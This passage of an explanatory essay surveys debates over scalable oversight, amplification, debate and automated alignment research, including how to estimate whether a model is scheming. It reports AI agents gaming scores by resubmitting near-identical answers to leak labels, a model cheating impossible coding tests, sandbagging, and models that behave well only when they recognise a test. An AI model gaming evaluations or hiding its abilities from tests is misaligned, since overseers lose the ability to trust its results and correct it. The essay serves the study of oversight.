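Christiano replied that the scheme had never assumed that well-meaning parts must add up to a well-meaning whole. In his view, a system becomes harmful when something in it searches hard for results that people wouldn't want. His plan is to begin with weak systems that contain no such search, combine them in ways that don't introduce one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning copies could carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that the plan would then have failed. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly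 about how far people can divide up thinking, and proposed settling this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

In such a task, researchers could divide up a plan with a damaging aim, give each copy one piece, and count how often the group notices the aim. If groups reliably solved problems beyond any member's understanding and also caught the aim, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If they solved the problems but missed the aim, that would be evidence against Christiano's view.

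### Do small departures grow?

Yudkowsky's second objection is to relying on imitation for safety. A perfect copy of a decent person would be equally decent, and he praised Christiano for seeing how much trouble this would avoid. But a system able to copy someone perfectly would already have to be extremely powerful, and its makers would need some other way to make it safe. An imperfect copy might lack exactly the qualities that matter. If the only test is whether people can tell the copy from the original, the copy could differ in any way they can't detect. The next model imitates a group of these copies, adding its own differences to theirs.

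Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not plausible. According to the FAQ, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance should come from further training in which the group rewards and inspects its work. He answers the worry about compounding by saying that the model has to learn to be corrigible, that is, to help people find and fix its faults. A model that is trying to help allows for the possibility that it has misunderstood, so it asks when it is unsure. Christiano's intuition is that this trait has a simple core that is easy to learn, and that a model with enough of it will act to strengthen it. If so, a slightly flawed model will help its overseers train a better one.

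The dispute is partly about the value of a factor, r. Suppose each round of training adds one unit of departure from what people want and multiplies the departure left over from earlier rounds by r.

| What happens to earlier departures | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half are corrected each round (r = 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| They stay the same (r = 1) | 10 | 100 |
| They grow by a tenth each round (r = 1.1) | 16 | about 138,000 |

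Christiano in effect expects r to be below one, at least for a model that starts out corrigible enough. If so, even a hundred rounds do little harm. But r could plausibly be above one, because a slightly overconfident model will ask fewer questions, so its overseers will correct it less often and it will become more overconfident. Both could be true if small departures shrink and large ones grow. It would then be vital to know where the boundary lies and to start with a departure small enough to shrink.

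It is also unclear whether a model can learn corrigibility from small pieces of work. *Prize for probable problems* lists a $5,000 award to Wei Dai for raising this difficulty in a contest for criticisms of Christiano's scheme. Suppose one copy receives the sub-question "Which argument would the undecided council member find hardest to resist?" The question could be part of an honest effort to explain the rail line or an effort to manipulate the council, and the copy cannot determine which from the question alone. Giving it more context would help, but would also make each piece larger and harder to check.

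The FAQ acknowledges that corrigibility may be hard to learn or easy to lose, in which case Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda. Researchers could look for evidence by starting with a model that has a known fault, running many rounds of training, and measuring the fault after each round. A steadily shrinking fault would support Christiano's view, at least for models of that size, while a fault that grew despite capable helpers would seriously weaken it.

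### The argument moves to larger systems

In the December 2022 discussion of AI-assisted supervision, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture asked Christiano how a supervising AI could learn to judge plans that are too dangerous to include in its training. Christiano asked why the planning AI should be able to come up with such plans if the supervisor, with the same data and much the same network, couldn't evaluate them, since any gain in ability ought to benefit both.

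This is probably Christiano's strongest point, because it means anyone who predicts failure must explain why a model would improve at planning but not at judging. The point would no longer be persuasive if researchers found models that planned well in new situations while their equally trained supervisors misjudged those plans.

Alfour's best reply was that a model that takes notes, uses tools and works with other models belongs to a larger system, and the thinking that matters may happen in that system instead of in any one model. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and the two agreed that even a model with only pencil and paper could in principle end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. But Christiano saw no reason to supervise only the network. If a plan would create a system that people can't control, the supervisor should count that among the plan's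 consequences and give the plan a low rating. Alfour's concern would look weaker if supervisors reliably predicted how such systems go wrong, and stronger if models that each passed every test alone did harm in groups.

They also disagreed about whether there would be warnings. Christiano expected AI systems to make visible, failed attempts at serious misbehaviour, and thought these would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Alfour expected systems to behave well outside the laboratory until they had enough power to succeed. The break-ins of July 2026 count against Alfour's prediction, at least for misbehaviour short of a takeover. But Christiano has become less confident about how people would respond to warnings. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

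### Yudkowsky and Irving, August 2026

Yudkowsky took up the question again with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records their 90-minute exchange at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns to state beliefs and holding up a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Irving raised his hand high when Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of any much like them. They went on to discuss scalable oversight in depth.

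The strongest argument for Irving's side comes from research on debate. The overseer doesn't need to match the model's ability, because an equally capable opponent searches for faults. The proofs state the conditions under which this would work, and researchers can test them one at a time. The approach would be in doubt if important questions rarely had stable arguments, or if well-trained debaters kept winning with falsehoods. In a discouraging early result, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate gave an AI judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged research.

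The strongest argument for Yudkowsky's side is still the one from 2018, that the people and copies overseeing a model cannot protect anyone from what they don't understand. His claim about institutions adds a second problem, because a method that works in the laboratory is useful only if companies apply it carefully and stop when it fails. Evidence against him would therefore have to include companies that found a serious fault in a powerful model and held the model back until they understood the cause.

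The two may disagree less about that second hurdle than the raised hand suggests. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Reed asked Irving how the leading companies plan to deal with a misaligned superintelligence. Irving expected some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. But he also said that the right time to slow down is now, and he thought an agreement among fewer than ten people could bring that about.

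## Can the method reach questions that no one can answer?

A company can hold back a dangerous model only if someone recognises the danger. The most direct test would be to give the model real power and see whether it misuses that power, but the misuse might do permanent damage. Researchers instead have to use indirect evidence to judge how likely a new model is to be scheming. This evidence includes the model's behaviour in staged situations, measurements of its internal activity, and experiments on weaker models.

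*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this question to a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, in which current AI agents help people study the next generation. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents are deployed and help assess their own successors. The loop resembles iterated amplification, with a whole research programme in place of one person and several copies of a model. The paper assumes that the agents are not sabotaging the work, and argues that they could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

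### Fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning experts can agree on the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success and competent judges may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, nobody can specify exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably. Supervision becomes difficult when people's judgement is systematically flawed, as it may well be when they judge how well a model's honesty in a test predicts its honesty in use.

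The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century with little evidence, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists were able to correct their mistake after decades, but a company that wrongly clears a powerful model may not get that chance.

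People make such mistakes without any AI, but agents' mistakes may well be harder to catch. Training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They can produce more papers than anyone can review carefully, and their later arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. Many current errors, however, are fairly easy to spot. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

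### Sub-questions that still need judgement

Factored cognition would divide the deployment question into smaller pieces, aiming to make each one easy to judge. Some would be easy, such as whether an experiment's code did what the write-up describes. Others would remain unclear, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about the new model. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all depend on a person being able to judge each final sub-question clearly and correctly.

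Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. The model then passes an experiment that an honest model would always pass. An optimistic expert thinks the experiment would expose a schemer 80% of the time, and should now put the chance of scheming at about 5%. A sceptic who thinks it would expose a schemer only 20% of the time should say about 17%. They agree about what happened in the experiment, so checking the code again won't settle which figure to pass up the tree.

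Developers could select and train better judges, or have experts compare and revise their estimates in a structured way. According to the paper, these measures would probably help but not be enough.

### Ten reassuring studies

Good answers to every sub-question can still produce a bad overall assessment. Suppose the team again starts at 20%, and the agents run ten studies, each putting the model in a different situation where a schemer might give itself away. All ten depend on the premise that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and the team is 90% sure of this. If the premise is true, each study has an even chance of exposing a scheming model, independently of the others. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well every time. An honest model always passes.

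The new model passes all ten studies. A schemer would pass any single study with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Someone who treats the studies as independent will calculate that a schemer would pass all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The chance that this model is scheming then seems to be

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%.

But the premise is true for all ten studies or false for all ten. The right probability that a schemer would pass them all is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and this gives

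(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

The risk is about one in 40, when it had seemed to be one in 1,600.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if treated as independent | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

No study in this example contains a mistake, so a critic who examined them one at a time would find nothing to report. More studies of the same kind would hardly help either, because the risk never falls below 2.4%. Testing the premise would help far more. If the team had been 99% sure of it, ten studies would have reduced the risk to about 0.3%.

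This calculation was possible because the team knew what the studies had in common. In practice, agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods, often without anyone noticing. Comparing studies in pairs won't always reveal the link. Suppose studies A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and study C is wrong exactly when only one of them is. Any two of the three then look independent, although any two together determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside becomes unreliable at once.

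Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing how the probability of each claim depends on the others, but this only helps with the dependencies someone has thought to include. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes measuring how well agents account for dependencies between claims by having them forecast sets of related events whose outcomes researchers can look up.

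### Writing the shared assumptions down

To calculate correctly, one accounts for the premise once and then judges each study in light of it. In 2020 Christiano proposed a similar approach, "learning the prior", for bodies of evidence too large for anyone to read. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

A developer might have records of thousands of safety tests on older models and of how each model later behaved. The usual approach would be to train a network on these records and use it to predict how a new model will behave. On unfamiliar cases, though, the network's predictions depend partly on accidents of training and may differ from what a sensible person would conclude from the same records. People can't correct the network by scoring its answers if they can't check them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives this difficulty as the motive for its proposal.

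Under Christiano's proposal, the system instead searches for a few pages of background notes, Z. People say how plausible the notes are in themselves. They also predict individual past cases while taking the notes as given, and a model learns to imitate these predictions so that nobody has to make thousands of them. The system looks for the notes that maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where x is a past case, y is what happened, and the sum runs over all the cases.

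For example, one set of notes might include the claim that models behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and a rival set the claim that they behave worse when they don't suspect one. Suppose people find the first claim three times as plausible. Using the first notes, they give the recorded outcome a 60% chance in each of 20 past cases, and using the rival notes they give it 70%. The rival notes then fit the records (0.7/0.6)²⁰ ≈ 22 times as well, so even after allowing for their lower plausibility they are ahead by about seven to one. People would use the winning notes to predict how the new model will behave, and no one would have to think about more than one case at a time at any stage.

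A few pages of notes might be enough to match an informed person, but not to surpass one. Christiano therefore suggested letting the notes grow into something like a library, and using amplification or debate to help people judge what follows from it. The proposal then depends on the methods it was supposed to help, and shares their trouble with obfuscated arguments. Searching for good notes may also be much harder than training a network directly. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of the idea, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

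*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a related way to reduce the evidence people have to check. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, designed to preserve as much of the information as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its success would be the training signal. People could carefully check five studies but not 500, and they would have fewer results to combine.

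However, this score rewards agreement with the old conclusions even if they are false. A condensed version of the ten studies might show readers the doubtful premise that the model cannot tell a test from real use, as well as reporting that it behaves well in tests. But a version that reported only the good behaviour would predict the ten conclusions just as well.

### Training on easier tasks instead

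The main alternative to better oversight is to train a model on tasks that people can supervise and rely on it to generalise, which means doing equally well on tasks they can't. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to test whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are already known. The two tasks look similar, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests are poor, it may have learned only what makes models pass them. To find out which it has learned, someone would have to judge the experiments it designs, which is the task people couldn't supervise.

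Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this may not show that generalisation works. People judge writing fairly reliably, so training on their ratings may explain the models' success.

Irving described a disagreement about this to 80,000 Hours. Around 2018, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI, Amodei expected that a model trained on many examples of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted this, because none of that training would come from systems beyond human ability. He later worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

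Reed, the interviewer, objected that a far more capable model would surely generalise the lesson. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with ability but thought developers were relying on it too much. He mentioned that training a model to write insecure code without warning comments has led it to praise dictators, and that training on good behaviour in some areas has improved behaviour in others. Training in one good or bad trait does seem to bring out others of the same kind, which is encouraging, but researchers mostly found out which ones by checking afterwards.

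Developers could combine the two approaches by training on the easier task, which takes fewer resources, and using a more resource-intensive oversight method on a sample of the harder one to check whether the skill carried over. This still requires an oversight method that works on the harder task.

### When a benchmark does the judging

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research on problems where a score can replace human judgement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

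Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. But when the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their implementation was partly to blame.

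The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. One was to submit the same set of answers twice with a single answer changed and see which version scored higher. This revealed the correct label for that question, and the agents used the method on the questions they were least sure of. On programming problems, some agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of using the weak model.

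In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents were scored on the geometric mean of their progress, so a method had to improve every benchmark for a fault to score above zero. The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flawed rewards) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

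Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

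In a trial closer to the deployment question, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap in automated audits. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

These strong results suggest that agents can take over much of the work on faults that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't settle the harder case, where no benchmark exists. A benchmark can replace human judgement only after someone has decided what to measure, and nobody has a benchmark for a fault that is undiscovered or appears once in a million conversations. The scores are also only evidence about how a model will behave in deployment. A scheming model would have good reason to do well on a deception benchmark, so someone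 still has to judge what a high score means. According to Wen and colleagues, the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them.

### Turning questions into tests

Transluce, an AI research organisation, wants to automate part of this step. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for an assistant that turns a question about a model into a test anyone can run.

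One question is when a model sandbags, or deliberately does worse than it could. In the plan's example, a short program generates 20 tasks of one kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems. The model attempts each task twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. Another model rates the replies for skill from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program counts this as sandbagging. The assistant must find kinds of task for which this happens.

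Transluce would run a huge number of such programs, hide some of their outputs, and train the assistant to predict them from the rest. The hidden outputs are the right answers, so no person has to judge the predictions. Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that these programs can express any well-defined question about a model's behaviour.

Chance will produce some false alarms. If ratings of equally good replies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap above 1.5 points will appear by luck in just under 1% of cases, so a search through 1,000 kinds of task would find about nine such gaps. People can expose most of these by running the program again with fresh tasks, and the plan includes letting them run the code.

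A poor translation of the question is harder to catch. For example, a model that can recognise a test without the label would sandbag both with and without it, and the program would find no gap between the two results. Transluce's assistant would at least write down its criterion, so a critic could object to it. But "is this model safe to deploy?" may not be well defined in the sense the hypothesis requires. People would also still have to combine the results of many tests that share assumptions.

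### Moral and philosophical questions

Even if the 2.5% risk estimate is correct, it isn't enough for a company to decide whether to deploy the model. Someone has to weigh that risk against the diseases the model might help cure, and decide how much risk people alive today may take on behalf of those born later. Amplification could divide these questions too, but some of the sub-questions would require moral judgements that can't be checked against known answers.

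Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and considers five ways this might happen:

1. People solve the problems first and build the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from people.
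4. Humanity stops developing technology at some point and reflects for thousands or millions of years.
5. AI systems stay corrigible and keep their users safe while those who care about philosophy work out the answers.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong along any of these routes, given commercial competition and how easily people's values can be corrupted. Amplification could contribute to the third route and would be a natural way to attempt the fifth.

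In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a reader called Shmi argued that lists of the only possible solutions usually reflect a lack of imagination. Shmi pointed out that quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics while remaining mathematically inconsistent, and suggested that AI alignment might also succeed without firm foundations. Another reader, William_S, asked whether we need the philosophical answers for a pretty good future or only for the best possible one. Dai granted there is a significant chance of getting lucky but did not want to rely on it.

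The longest exchange was with Rohin Shah, who now works on amplified oversight at Google DeepMind. Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI, because people could use its help to work on the philosophical problems. Dai answered that an assistant's questions and arguments might corrupt the user's values, and that to prevent this, the assistant would have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Shah suggested that the assistant could hold back risky questions until it and its users had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. But people would have to judge that theory while their own values were still open to the same corruption.

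Dai also argued that AI can safely push technology much harder than philosophy, because experiments show when technical work has gone wrong. Shah accepted this for AI that learns to do philosophy directly. The lack of a similar check in philosophy is a serious problem for amplification too, since researchers have tested assisted judgement almost entirely on questions with known answers.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics or computer science. If he is right, the AI systems that have advanced those fields so quickly may advance philosophy too. However, philosophers have nothing comparable to the proof checkers that catch mistakes in mathematics. An assistant also can't help with a question nobody thinks to ask. Forethought's *Could AI help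 solve philosophy*, a later interview with Dai, discusses such "illegible problems", which are crucially important but which almost everyone has overlooked.

### What proponents now expect

The developers of these methods don't claim to know that the methods can reach questions no one can answer, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan treats this only as a hypothesis. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any current oversight method will keep working as models grow stronger. He thinks experiments may not reveal the obstacles in time, because today's models can argue against each other for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops. People can debate for hours, and a superintelligent system presumably could too.

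Irving's organisation, Resolution, is therefore spreading its effort across six areas: scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory, the study of the personas that models adopt, the theory of agents, and philosophy. It is relying heavily on mathematics, partly because leading companies do so little of it and partly because AI systems can make fast progress where a program can check their proofs. It also plans small experiments that reproduce a problem expected only in much stronger systems. If he had to guess what will work, Irving would pick some combination of scalable oversight, personas and a better understanding of how models learn. He hopes that models supervising one another will correct enough of their own errors that people need to aim only roughly right. He does not expect people to succeed if they have to hit a precise target.

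There may be little time to find out. Irving's single most likely forecast is superintelligence within two to three years. In the November interview with Patel, Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

According to Patel's summary of the interview, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves. People would then have to decide whether the proposed solution was sound, probably in a hurry and with help from the systems that produced it. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, they may be unable to slow down even when they can see something going wrong.
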